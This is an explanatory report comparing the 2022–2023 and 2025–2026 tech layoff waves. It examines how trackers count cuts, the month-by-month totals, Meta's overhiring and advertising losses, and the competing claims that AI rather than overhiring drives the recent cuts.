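# How the 2025–2026 tech layoffs differ from those of 2022–2023

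## What are the two waves, and what is said to separate them?

Technology companies have cut jobs on a large scale twice since the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2022–2023 wave began in early 2022 and peaked in early 2023. The 2025–2026 wave was still under way in late October 2026, when *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) put that year's total at about 196,000 workers. Many commentators see little in common between the two waves. They say companies cut jobs in the first to undo a hiring boom and are cutting them in the second to rebuild around artificial intelligence. Others think the second wave continues the same correction, with AI as the excuse.

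### Dating the waves

The first wave grew out of the pandemic. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) attributes the following sequence to Roger Lee, who has tracked tech layoffs since 2020 and runs the website Layoffs.fyi. People moved their work, shopping and social lives online. Tech companies hired fast from late 2020 through 2021 to meet the demand, and low interest rates made it easy to raise the money. Both conditions reversed in early 2022. Start-ups made most of the cuts at first, and the large companies followed in late 2022 and early 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and 10,000 more in March 2023 (The Next Web, 2026).

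Early rounds of the second wave included Meta's cut of 3,600 jobs in January 2025. Intel and Microsoft made larger cuts later that year. Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October and announced about 16,000 more cuts in January 2026. Helhoski and VanderKnyff also list 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block in February and 30,000 at the software company Oracle in April. Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, on 20 May. Several of these employers pointed to AI, either as a tool that lets fewer people do the work or as an investment they had to pay for.

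2024 belongs to neither wave, although it had many layoffs. Layoffs.fyi counted 152,922 at 551 companies that year, more than the 122,549 at 257 companies in 2025, when the second wave began. A tally of US-based companies by the data firm Crunchbase, cited in TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026), does show a dip, from 191,000 in 2023 to 95,667 in 2024, followed by a rise to 127,000 in 2025. Even in that tally, the 2024 figure is slightly higher than the one for 2022. TechTarget groups 2024 with 2025 as the years when AI became a factor.

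AI does not cleanly separate the two waves either. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, during the first wave, and Fortune (2025) noted that the release coincided with the end of the pandemic hiring binge, which makes it hard to isolate AI's part in the weak hiring that followed. The boundary between the waves is a convention that is useful for comparison, but the dates alone are not evidence that the cause of the layoffs changed.

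### What counts as a cut

A layoff ends a job for business reasons, not because of anything the worker did. Meta described its January 2025 cuts as performance-based, which would mean they weren't layoffs, but The Next Web reports that people with positive reviews were also cut.

An announced job cut is one that an employer says it plans, and it may take years or never happen in full. In May 2026, sources told the Wall Street Journal that PayPal aimed to cut about 20% of its workforce over two to three years, which could come to 4,760 people. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) said it was unclear how many of those jobs, if any, would go in May, but Business Today's *May Mayhem 2026* (2026) listed all 4,760 people as already laid off. Announcements can also include vacant positions, as when Meta closed about 6,000 of them alongside its 8,000 dismissals.

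Companies also shrink by attrition, when they do not replace people who leave. Layoff counts exclude both attrition and new hiring, so a company's headcount can move quite differently from its layoffs. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), 77,986 at the end of March 2026, a fall of 879 in a quarter when it cut roughly 2,200 jobs. New hires would explain the gap, as would laid-off employees who were still on the payroll during their notice periods.

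A middle manager ranks between senior executives and the people who do the work. An individual contributor is an employee who manages nobody. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager, and it determines how many managers a company needs. If every manager has five direct reports, 625 individual contributors need 125 managers, who need 25 managers of their own, who need 5, who need 1, for a total of 156 managers in four layers. With a span of 25, the same 625 people need 26 managers in two layers.

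Flattening is the removal of such layers, which does not necessarily put the managers out of work. According to People Matters' *After layoffs, Meta turns managers into individual contributor roles amid AI restructuring*, Meta moved some engineering managers back into individual contributor jobs, although the news came from a single manager's LinkedIn post. The idea is not new. During the first wave, Fortune (2023) traced the ideal of the lean organisation to Jack Welch's General Electric in the 1980s, and added that the number of middle managers at American companies grew in that decade and the next.

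Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for the largest tech companies now mostly means data centres and AI chips. A company deducts the cost of these assets from profit over the years it expects to use them, but deducts most wages in the year it pays them. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025 and that the company expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Entrepreneur's *US Tech Layoffs Hit a Two-Year High in May* (2026) reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend $725 billion for the year, up 77%.

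A job cut is AI-attributed if the employer named AI as a reason for it, whether or not AI now does the work. AI washing is when an employer names AI as the reason for a cut it made on other grounds. The share of the second wave that is AI washing is disputed.

### The contrast as commentators drew it in May 2026

Layoffs.fyi recorded more than 28,000 tech layoffs in May 2026, and a number of articles that month argued that this wave was different. One of the fullest was The State of AI's *111,000 Layoffs, Revenue Up* (2026), a newsletter piece published on 29 May by Outlever, a company that sells editorial services. It is not research, and some of its numbers are unreliable. For example, it reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut 550 jobs, while Business Today reports more than 1,100. But it states the argument clearly enough to check.

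The State of AI argues that layoffs in 2022 and 2023 accompanied slowing revenue and panic about costs, while those in 2026 accompany faster growth and more investment. Its main example is Intuit, which makes TurboTax and QuickBooks. Intuit disclosed a cut of 17% of its workforce, about 3,000 jobs, in the same regulatory filing in which it raised its revenue forecast to at least $21.3 billion, a rise of 13 to 14%. The company expected one-off charges of $300 million to $340 million, or roughly $100,000 to $113,000 per job, after which it would no longer pay those salaries. The State of AI concludes that money is moving "from people to compute" and that the change is permanent, though Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said the cuts had "nothing to do with AI".

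Much of the month's commentary was about Meta because it took part in both waves. Everhem's blog post *Why the Tech Layoffs of 2026 Are Completely Different* (2026) concluded from Meta's May layoffs that record revenues no longer protect tech workers. AlgeriaTech (2026) wrote that Meta removed roles a leaner business did not need in 2023, whereas in 2026 it was reorganising its engineers into AI-focused "pods". Quiroz-Gutierrez focused on the change in tone. In 2022 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." The May 2026 memo contained no such admission and warned that "success isn't a given" in the AI race, a few weeks after Meta had reported quarterly revenue up 33%.

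The contrast predates that month. In an article on Magzter from no later than December 2025, a commentator named Chakraborty described the layoffs as "more about redesigning for future competitiveness than undoing pandemic over-hiring". Yang (2026) disputed this view in *Enough With the "AI Made Us Do It" Layoff Memo*, which parodies the standard announcement and then translates it to mean that the company hired too many people while money was cheap, now needs to cut costs, and finds AI agents easy to blame.

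### Five claims inside the contrast

Articles of this kind combine at least five claims that can be tested separately, and any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

One claimed difference is that overhiring and a downturn caused the first wave, while AI is causing the second. Quartz (2026) attributed Meta's 2022–2023 cuts to a falling share price and post-pandemic demand that never arrived. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* (2026) called the latest round "something new", an open trade of headcount for computing power. The distinction holds only if the later cuts have a cause other than surplus staff left over from 2020 and 2021. Fortune (2026), however, blamed the 2025 cuts on both rapid AI adoption and the industry's correction of its pandemic hiring.

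Companies are also said to have been financially weak when they cut jobs in 2022–2023 and to be strong now. Company accounts can largely settle whether that is true, but they can't establish why the companies cut jobs, although The State of AI uses them to do so. It concedes that some of the 2026 cuts attributed to AI are late corrections for overhiring, but argues that the finances set this wave apart. Yet a company with record profits can also have too many employees and decide to cut jobs for that reason.

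The two waves are also said to differ in who lost their jobs, with the earlier cuts falling on staff in general and the current ones on managers. The State of AI refers to "coordination-heavy" roles, held by people who pass information between teams, track which team is waiting for which, and report on progress. Its example is a programme manager who coordinates three teams on shared work, a job it expects AI agents to absorb. But the same article reports that Meta's cuts reached core engineering, product design and cybersecurity. Testing the claim would require comparing managers' share of the layoffs with their share of the workforce in both waves.

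A fourth claim is that companies are now redesigning teams and not only shrinking them. Meta planned to move 7,000 employees into AI-focused roles in the week it dismissed 8,000, and Semafor (2026) quoted its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, on a vision in which "our agents primarily do the work". The State of AI reports, at third hand, that ten Nvidia engineers running AI agents do what used to take the same ten and a support team of six. It is harder to show that a team has been redesigned than that it has shrunk, because somebody has to describe how the work passes between people and software, and whether as much of it gets done.

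The last claim is that the jobs came back after the first wave and will not come back after the second. The Next Web reports that Meta rehired heavily through 2024 and 2025 and finished 2025 with 6% more employees than a year before. The Default State's *The Tech Job Market for Laid-Off Workers Is Different This Time* (2026) argues that in most past downturns engineers found similar work within a year or two, and that the routes back are now disappearing. But its comparisons are with the dot-com collapse, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic shock of 2020, so the claim that jobs recovered after 2022–2023 needs separate evidence. The claim that jobs will not return after the second wave is a forecast. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) proposes checking it over the next few years by watching whom the companies hire. It suggests that the case for AI looks good if companies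 hire people with different skills, change how the work is done and become more capable, but that the cynics were right if companies simply keep the savings on wages.

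## How many jobs were cut in each wave?

The two best-known counts disagree about which wave was larger. Layoffs.fyi counted about 428,000 tech layoffs worldwide in 2022 and 2023, and 246,000 from January 2025 to the start of September 2026, making the second wave a little over half the size of the first so far. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find work, counted about 265,000 announced tech cuts in the US in 2022 and 2023, and at least 332,000 from January 2025 to November 2026, making the second wave already a quarter larger.

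### How the trackers count

Roger Lee adds a layoff to Layoffs.fyi, which covers companies worldwide, if the press has reported it, the company has announced it or he can verify it some other way. He leaves out rumours, and the figures are "likely an undercount", according to the site. Lee has no strict definition of a tech company. He counts businesses that sell software and usually those that have raised venture capital, so the tracker includes many start-ups.

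The site's totals change as late reports arrive. Fortune (2023) took its 2022 figure of 153,160 from the site in early January 2023. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) gives a later figure of 164,969, almost 8% higher. The 2025 total rose only from 122,549 to 122,606, although the number of companies counted rose from 257 to 278. Either the 21 added companies made tiny cuts or gave no numbers, or Lee lowered some other entries.

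Challenger counts the job cuts that US-based employers in every industry say they plan. It lists financial technology (fintech) and telecommunications separately from technology, so its tech total for 2026 leaves out 15,034 fintech cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Challenger also counts planned cuts that will take years to carry out. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and Challenger's figure for consumer products that month was 16,807, up from 2,304 a year earlier.

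Crunchbase's 2025 total covers only US-based tech companies, yet it is higher than the worldwide total on Layoffs.fyi. The two sources must therefore define tech companies differently or include different cuts.

TrueUp, a job-search platform, has much higher totals. It counts people whose layoffs have only been announced as well as those already laid off, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). Gonzales adds that it covers all staff at tech companies, including those in non-technical jobs. A count attributed to the website TradingPlatforms is nearly as high, at 163,427 announced layoffs by 8 August, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026).

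Some published totals combine several sources. IEEE ComSoc reported 184,000 layoffs for 2025 up to 21 October, drawing on TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, the news site TechCrunch and WARN notices, which are the advance warnings of mass layoffs that US law requires of larger employers. A WARN notice usually covers one workplace, while a tracker may list the company's worldwide cut. Adding the two without matching them counts the same people twice. A combined total also can't independently confirm the figures from the trackers it uses.

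It is also unclear whether buyouts, in which employees accept money to leave, should count as layoffs. They are voluntary, but *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* (McIntyre, 2026) includes buyouts at Microsoft, Oracle and Google among the layoffs.

| Year | Layoffs.fyi (worldwide) | Challenger (US employers) | Crunchbase (US companies) | TrueUp (worldwide) | TradingPlatforms (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
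| 2022 | 164,969 | 97,171 | under 95,667 | – | – |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 168,032 | 191,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 133,988 | 95,667 | – | – |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 153,536 (to November) | 127,000 | 245,953 | – |
| 2026 | 123,305 (to 2 September) | 178,450 (to November) | – | 196,349 (to 23 October) | 163,427 (to 8 August) |

Excluding December, which is usually a small month for tech in this series, Challenger counted about 81,000 tech job cuts in 2022, 163,600 in 2023, 130,700 in 2024, 153,500 in 2025 and 178,450 in 2026. The 2026 total is 16% above 2025 and 9% above 2023. It also exceeds the firm's previous full-year record for tech, 168,395 in 2001. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Challenger's *December 2023 Challenger Report* (2024), the 2024 figure from CME Group, and the 2025 figure from the firm's November *Challenger Report* (2025).

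In Layoffs.fyi's count, by contrast, 2023 is the peak by a wide margin. Differences in coverage and timing probably explain much of the disagreement. The first wave included hundreds of start-ups and foreign companies, which a count of US employers' announcements would largely miss. The second wave includes large planned cuts that Challenger can count in full on the day they are announced. Layoffs.fyi is the better guide to how many people lost jobs worldwide, and by its count the first wave was clearly larger. Challenger's figures are better evidence of what US employers plan to cut, and those plans are at least as severe now as they were in 2023.

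### Why the totals for 2026 differ by more than 70,000

The 2026 totals in the table range from 123,305 (Layoffs.fyi, to 2 September) to 196,349 (TrueUp, to 23 October), a gap of about 73,000. Part of the gap arises because TrueUp's count runs seven weeks longer. TrueUp had counted about 135,700 people by mid-May. If its total then grew at a steady rate until 23 October, it would have been roughly 177,000 on 2 September. On that assumption, the different dates account for about 19,000 of the gap, and differences in method account for the other 54,000.

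The same calculation gives about 168,000 for TrueUp on 8 August, within 3% of the TradingPlatforms figure. The two trackers may draw on the same reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that these higher counts are right.

Much of the remaining gap must come from announced cuts that Layoffs.fyi has not accepted as layoffs, but uncertainty about single companies also matters, most clearly for Oracle. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), using Layoffs.fyi, puts Oracle's cuts at close to 21,000. Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026) gives 25,254. A third tracker, Skillsyncer, counts 30,254, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026* (2026). The last two figures differ by exactly 5,000, which suggests that both add the same small, precise number to different round estimates.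 If TrueUp uses the highest of the three figures, its difference from the Layoffs.fyi count for Oracle explains about a sixth of the 54,000.

Layoffs.fyi seems to have revised entries like this. Helhoski and VanderKnyff reported more than 92,000 layoffs for 2026 by 23 April, and the site recorded more than 28,000 in May, for a total of over 120,000. Microsoft then cut about 4,800 jobs in July, which should have brought the total to about 125,000 even without any other cuts that summer. But on 2 September the total was 123,305. Lee must have lowered some earlier entries, most likely Oracle's, since Helhoski and VanderKnyff had listed it at 30,000.

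Trackers also differ in how they handle cuts that a company announces only as a percentage of its staff. Skillsyncer omits them, while another tracker might multiply the percentage by the last known headcount. Both choices are defensible, but if a company with 50,000 employees announced a 10% cut, their totals would differ by 5,000 jobs.

### Month by month

In the US, the first wave began in earnest in November 2022, when tech companies announced 52,771 job cuts, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November 2022* (2022) described as the sector's highest monthly total since 2000. Tech companies had announced only about 18,600 cuts in the first nine months of the year and 9,587 in October, according to Challenger's monthly figures, which InvestmentWiki's *Challenger Job Cuts* reproduces in part. Challenger's *Dec 2022 Challenger Report* added 16,193 for December. For January 2023, Bloomberg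 Law's *US Employers Announced More Than 100,000 Job Cuts in January* (2023) attributed 41% of 102,943 cuts to tech, or about 42,000.

Those three months account for roughly 42% of the tech cuts Challenger counted in 2022 and 2023. Cuts stayed heavy for another six months. Challenger's totals imply about 104,000 from February to July 2023, or about 17,000 a month. They fell steeply that summer, and no month from August to December had more than 6,524.

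Layoffs.fyi's count peaks at the same time. Zee Business' *Tech companies laid off 226,000 employees to date* (2023) reported that Layoffs.fyi had counted 75,912 job cuts in January 2023, a third of the year's total when the article was published.

The second wave has lasted longer and come in bursts. Tech employers announced 5,639 cuts in September 2025, 33,281 in October, according to *Tech Industry Faces Steepest Job Cuts in Over Two Decades*, and 12,377 in November. They announced more than 52,000 in the first quarter of 2026, including 18,720 in March. That quarterly total was the highest for a first quarter since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026). Cuts have averaged about 16,000 a month in 2026, compared with 14,000 in 2023, but have been less concentrated in a single season.

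TrueUp's running totals show that layoffs surged in the spring of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) reported that 171 layoffs had affected 59,121 people by late March, an average of 704 a day, and projected 265,000 by the end of the year. The rate then doubled to about 1,500 a day between late March and mid-May, before dropping to fewer than 400 a day from mid-May to late October. At that slower rate, 2026 would finish at around 220,000, below both the projection and TrueUp's total for 2025. TrueUp's data therefore don't support the idea that the second wave grew in its second year, although Challenger's do.

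The most recent months have been quieter. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) describes a tally of just over 5,000 job cuts for October 2026, though the tally mixes plans, press reports and tracker entries. Challenger's figure for November was 6,949, down 44% from a year earlier. Both figures are close to the levels of late 2023, when the first wave had died down. But September 2025 was just as quiet, and October 2025 was one of the worst months of the second wave.

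### Fewer companies, larger cuts

The clearest difference between the waves is the number of companies involved. Layoffs.fyi listed more than a thousand companies a year that cut jobs in the first wave, and has listed fewer than 300 a year in the second. The average cut per company is the site's total for the year divided by the number of companies. It combines all of a company's rounds in that year.

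| Year | Companies with layoffs | Average jobs cut per company |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,061 | 155 |
| 2023 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 278 | 441 |
| 2026 (to 2 September) | 289 | 427 |

Some of the fourfold drop in the number of companies may reflect coverage, because a start-up laying off twenty people was news in 2022 and may not be now. But a great many layoffs would have to be missing to account for a drop that large. The number of companies had also already halved in 2024, before the second wave began, while the average cut rose.

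A handful of large companies made nearly half of the cuts both at the height of the first wave and in the first eight months of 2026. fDi Intelligence found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce made nearly half of the 147,000 cuts between October 2022 and January 2023. Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta made 48% of the cuts on Layoffs.fyi in the 2026 period. Far fewer small and medium-sized companies are now cutting jobs alongside the large ones.

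The share of tech workers who lost their jobs is harder to determine, because the trackers count different populations and none of them matches an official definition of tech employment. Still, Layoffs.fyi counted only 47% as many layoffs in 2025 as in 2023, so the share of workers affected must have fallen unless tech employment shrank by more than half. On Challenger's figures, the share of US tech workers affected was higher in 2026 than in 2023, unless US tech employment grew by more than 9% in between.

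IEEE ComSoc put the combined headcount of big tech at about 2.17 million. The cuts that fDi Intelligence attributed to five companies over four months equal a little over 3% of that, and the cuts at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the first eight months of 2026 equal 1.5%. These percentages are crude because the companies that made the cuts don't exactly match those in the headcount. They also understate the share of office staff who were cut, because the headcount includes Amazon's warehouse workers.

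### Tech against the rest of the economy

In 2026, job cuts have risen in tech but fallen in most of the US economy. Blumenfeld reports that employers in all industries announced 692,510 cuts up to November, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier, while tech companies announced 16% more. Tech's share of all announced cuts doubled from 13% to 26%.

Much of the overall fall was unrelated to business conditions. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme to shrink the federal government, and those did not recur on nearly the same scale. Excluding them, announced cuts still fell by about 21%, and retail and warehousing each fell by 77%. Tech cuts therefore rose relative to those in other industries, but the headline comparison overstates the difference.

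Tech also stood out at the start of the first wave. US employers announced 363,824 job cuts in 2022, then the second-lowest annual total since Challenger's records began in 1993, and tech made up 27% of them. In 2023 total cuts nearly doubled, as retail, finance and health care all announced more cuts along with tech. In 2026, by contrast, only nine of the 30 industries that Challenger tracks have announced more cuts than the year before.

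All of these figures are for announced cuts. They can be checked against the US government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks employers how many people they laid off or discharged during the month. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* gives 12.1 million for January to July 2026, or about 1.7 million a month, including temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance. The announced cuts counted by Challenger averaged 63,000 a month in 2026, less than 4% of the monthly JOLTS figure.

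Announced cuts fell by 41% up to November, but layoffs and discharges up to July fell by only 1.4%. Announcements come mostly from large employers and fluctuate far more than actual layoffs, so a 16% rise in announced tech cuts doesn't necessarily mean that 16% more tech workers lost their jobs.

The national survey total is too broad to show what happened in tech, because even the 52,771 cuts of November 2022 would be only 3% of a typical month's layoffs. The nearest official measure is the JOLTS layoff rate for the information sector, which gives layoffs as a percentage of employment. It is an imperfect match because the sector combines software and internet companies with film studios, broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies, and excludes Amazon's retail business and the manufacturers of chips and computers. The rate could stay flat despite heavy cuts at the companies in the headlines,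 and a rise could be due as much to layoffs in film as to layoffs in tech.

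## What caused the 2022–2023 cuts?

The usual explanation is that tech companies hired for a pandemic boom and had too many people when it ended. Figures from the largest companies mostly support this, but much of Meta's surplus hiring took place in 2022, when the boom was already over. Meta and Microsoft were also still very profitable when they cut jobs, so they had some choice about when and how deeply to cut. Investors and the example of other companies probably influenced those choices.

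### From lockdown boom to rate shock

When the 2020 lockdowns moved work and shopping online, revenue at internet companies rose much faster than planned. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) recalled that many people had expected "a permanent acceleration". He had expected it too, so he increased Meta's investments.

Borrowing was also cheap. The US Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022, and investors paid high prices for companies that promised growth. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and the business software company Salesforce hired 126,170 people in 2020 and 2021, a combined increase of 35%.

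Inflation rose in 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates seven times that year (Bove, 2023, *Salesforce cuts 10% of staff in layoffs*). Share prices fell, and tech shares fell the most.

Higher interest rates especially hurt growth companies, whose profits are mostly expected years from now, because investors discount future profits by the return they could earn elsewhere. If the annual return they require rises from 7% to 9%, a $100 profit expected in ten years loses 17% of its present value, falling from about $51 to $42, while the same profit expected next year loses less than 2%. This makes it harder to justify hiring people now for later growth. Start-ups that depended on new investment felt this first, which would explain why they were cutting jobs months before the large companies.

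Revenue also weakened because companies worried about inflation and a recession spent less on digital advertising, the main source of income for both Meta and Google. Google's advertising revenue fell from $56.3 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $54.5 billion in the third, according to WNYC's *Meta reports another drop in revenue* (2022).

### Meta kept hiring after its growth stopped

Meta, then called Facebook, had 44,942 employees at the end of 2019 (Facebook, 2020). By the end of September 2022 it had 87,314, an increase of 94%. The pandemic hardly changed the company's average growth rate over this period. Its headcount had grown 26% in 2019, and at that rate it would have reached about 85,000 by September 2022.

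Meta's revenue at first kept pace with its hiring, rising by 67% between 2019 and 2021, from $70.7 billion to $117.9 billion, while the number of employees rose by 60%. In 2022 revenue growth fell behind, as the company's quarterly results show. All changes in this table are from a year earlier, and the second column of figures removes the effect of exchange rates.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue at constant exchange rates | Costs | Employees at end of quarter |
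|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2021 | +20% | +21% | +38% | 71,900 |
| Q1 2022 | +7% | +10% | +31% | about 78,000 |
| Q2 2022 | −1% | +3% | +22% | 83,553 |
| Q3 2022 | −4% | +2% | +19% | 87,314 |
| Q4 2022 | −4% | +2% | +22% | 86,482 |

The last headcount still includes most of the 11,000 people Meta laid off in November, and the last cost figure includes $4.2 billion in restructuring charges.

Meta's revenue fell for the first time in the second quarter of 2022. The company blamed weak demand for advertising and said it had reduced its hiring plans (Meta, *Announces Plans for Chief Financial Officer Transition and Chief Strategy Officer Appointment*, 2022). Yet it added about 3,800 people over the next three months. It added about 15,400 in the first nine months of the year, while its revenue was nearly unchanged from the same period of 2021.

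Meta's revenue fell in 2022 because a strong dollar reduced the value of sales made in other currencies. Without that effect, revenue would have grown slightly in every quarter. Even without it, though, growth would have dropped from 37% in 2021 to about 4% in 2022, and Meta had hired for a rate closer to 37%.

At Meta, this hiring and other spending reduced profit more than lost sales did. Meta (2022) reported that its operating profit fell from $10.4 billion in the third quarter of 2021 to $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022. Lower revenue accounted for $1.3 billion of the drop and higher costs for $3.5 billion. Most of the added cost was in research and development, where spending rose 45%.

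### Apple and the price of an ad

The advertising slump had a cause specific to companies like Meta. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta had relied on this tracking to choose who saw an ad and to find out whether that person later bought the product.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022), Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, described two effects. Targeting became less accurate, so advertisers had to spend more to win each customer. Measuring the sales an ad produced also became harder, so an advertiser could get good results without knowing it. Small businesses that depended on digital ads were especially exposed.

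Fortune (2022) reported that Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, expected Apple's change to cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" in 2022, or almost 9% of its 2021 advertising revenue. Meta's shares fell about 25% the day after the forecast.

That loss is large but explains only part of the slowdown. If Meta had earned the missing $10 billion and exchange rates had not changed, its 2022 revenue would have risen by about 12%, only a third of its 2021 growth rate. This estimate probably overstates Apple's effect, since the tracking limits had already reduced revenue in the second half of 2021.

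Online commerce had also slowed after the boom of 2020, and TikTok was competing for users' time. Meta had responded by promoting Reels, its own short videos, which carried fewer ads than the main feed and earned less. In the third quarter of 2022, Meta showed 17% more ads than a year earlier, but the average price of an ad was 18% lower, so advertising revenue fell by about 4%. Weak demand, poorer targeting, the strong dollar and the shift to Reels all lowered that price, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

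On 9 November 2022 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. He attributed the revenue shortfall to the return of online commerce to its earlier trend, the economic downturn, competition and "ads signal loss", meaning the loss of data caused by Apple's change. The layoffs disproportionately affected recruiters because Meta planned to hire fewer people in 2023.

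Meta reduced other spending at the same time. For the last quarter of 2022, it recorded $975 million in severance and other staff costs, $1.9 billion for closing offices and $1.3 billion for abandoned data-centre assets (Meta, 2023). It also lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2023. Meta was already investing in AI, but in this round it cut both staff and construction.

### What the other companies said

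Amazon and Salesforce announced large cuts on 4 January 2023, Microsoft on 18 January and Alphabet on 20 January. The companies' circumstances differed, but their chief executives gave similar reasons in their letters.

Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which cut about 10% of its workforce, was the bluntest. In a letter attached to the company's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to US regulators, he wrote that "we hired too many people" as revenue accelerated in the pandemic. Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs, and Pichai told staff in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future* that the company had "hired for a different economic reality". That explanation puts more of the blame on the economy, although he also took "full responsibility" for the decisions behind the cuts. Coniam and Love (2023) report in *Google CEO stands by his decision to lay off 12,000 workers* that he told employees a few days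 later that the problem would have become "much worse" without clear action as growth slowed.

At Amazon, Jassy mentioned an "uncertain economy" and rapid hiring over several years. The company planned to eliminate just over 18,000 jobs, most of them in its stores and human resources divisions. The Hill noted that this was a small fraction of Amazon's 1.5 million employees. But most of those employees work in warehouses and deliveries, and Day and Soper (2023) reported that the cuts fell on corporate staff. The cuts were the largest in the company's history and came as online sales growth was slowing.

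Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce. In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, its chief executive, Nadella (2023), wrote that customers who had spent heavily on technology in the pandemic now wanted to "do more with less", and that Microsoft would bring its costs into line with its revenue. He admitted no mistake, but Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune (2023) that much of the cause was "overexuberance in hiring".

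AI appears in three of these five letters. Zuckerberg listed Meta's AI recommendation system among the priorities that would receive more resources. Pichai wrote that "being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others", and presented AI as one of those bets. Nadella called AI the next major wave of computing and said Microsoft would keep hiring in strategic areas. None of the three said AI could do the work of the people being laid off, but the idea of moving money from existing jobs to AI was already present in the first wave.

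These letters are better evidence of what the companies wanted staff and investors to believe than of why they acted. A chief executive who blames the economy or an honest forecasting error avoids harder questions about strategy. Zuckerberg, for example, did not mention in his letter that Reality Labs, the division building his virtual-reality "metaverse", was heading for an operating loss of $13.7 billion for the year.

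### How much of the hiring did the cuts undo?

The companies cut fewer than half as many jobs as they had added, which suggests that overhiring was not the only cause. The table compares the increase in headcount with the cuts announced in the winter of 2022–2023.

| Company | Before | Near the peak | Added | Cut | Cut as share of added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 44,942 (Dec 2019) | 87,314 (Sept 2022) | 42,372 | 11,000 | 26% |
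| Salesforce | 48,000 (pre-pandemic) | 80,000 (Jan 2023) | 32,000 | 8,000 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 163,000 (June 2020) | 221,000 (June 2022) | 58,000 | 10,000 | 17% |

The Salesforce figures come from Gizmodo and include people who joined through acquisitions, such as the messaging company Slack, so Salesforce did not recruit all 32,000 itself. Microsoft's starting figure is from a few months into the pandemic, which makes its increase look slightly smaller.

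Meta went further than the others, announcing another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023 and closing 5,000 vacancies as part of what Zuckerberg called a "year of efficiency". At the end of that month, with the November layoffs counted but the new cuts not yet in effect, it still had 77,114 employees (Meta, 2023), about 5,000 more than at the end of 2021. By the end of 2023 it had 67,317 (Meta, 2024). It had cut 19,997 from its peak headcount, or 47% of the number it had added between 2019 and then.

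A low percentage is consistent with overhiring, because these companies had also grown and needed some of the new staff. Only the employees beyond that need were surplus. Meta's surplus can be roughly estimated by assuming that it needed as many employees per dollar of revenue in 2022 as in 2019. On that basis, it would have employed about 74,100 people in 2022, about 13,200 fewer than it had at the peak. It laid off 11,000 in November 2022, which is close to that estimate.

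The March 2023 cuts are harder to explain by overhiring. Meta had 77,114 employees, only about 3,000 above the estimated supportable headcount, when it set out to cut another 10,000. But US consumer prices rose by roughly 14% between 2019 and 2022, and adjusting Meta's revenue for that lowers the estimate to about 65,000. Both rounds together then look like a correction for overhiring. The calculation supports overhiring as the main cause of the first round, but its result for the second depends on whether revenue is adjusted for inflation.

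Meta may have cut too many jobs. Its revenue grew 16% in 2023, and in February 2024 it told investors that payroll costs would rise as it worked down a "hiring underrun", meaning it had fewer employees than planned.

### Pressure from investors

Investors had openly asked for cuts at several of these companies. Lev-Ram (2023) reported that activist investors, who buy shares to push for changes, demanded greater efficiency at Salesforce before the layoffs. The company's filing listed better operating margins as one aim of its layoff plan. Love, Alba and Bergen (2023) reported in *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* that Alphabet's cuts also followed investors' demands for tighter control of spending.

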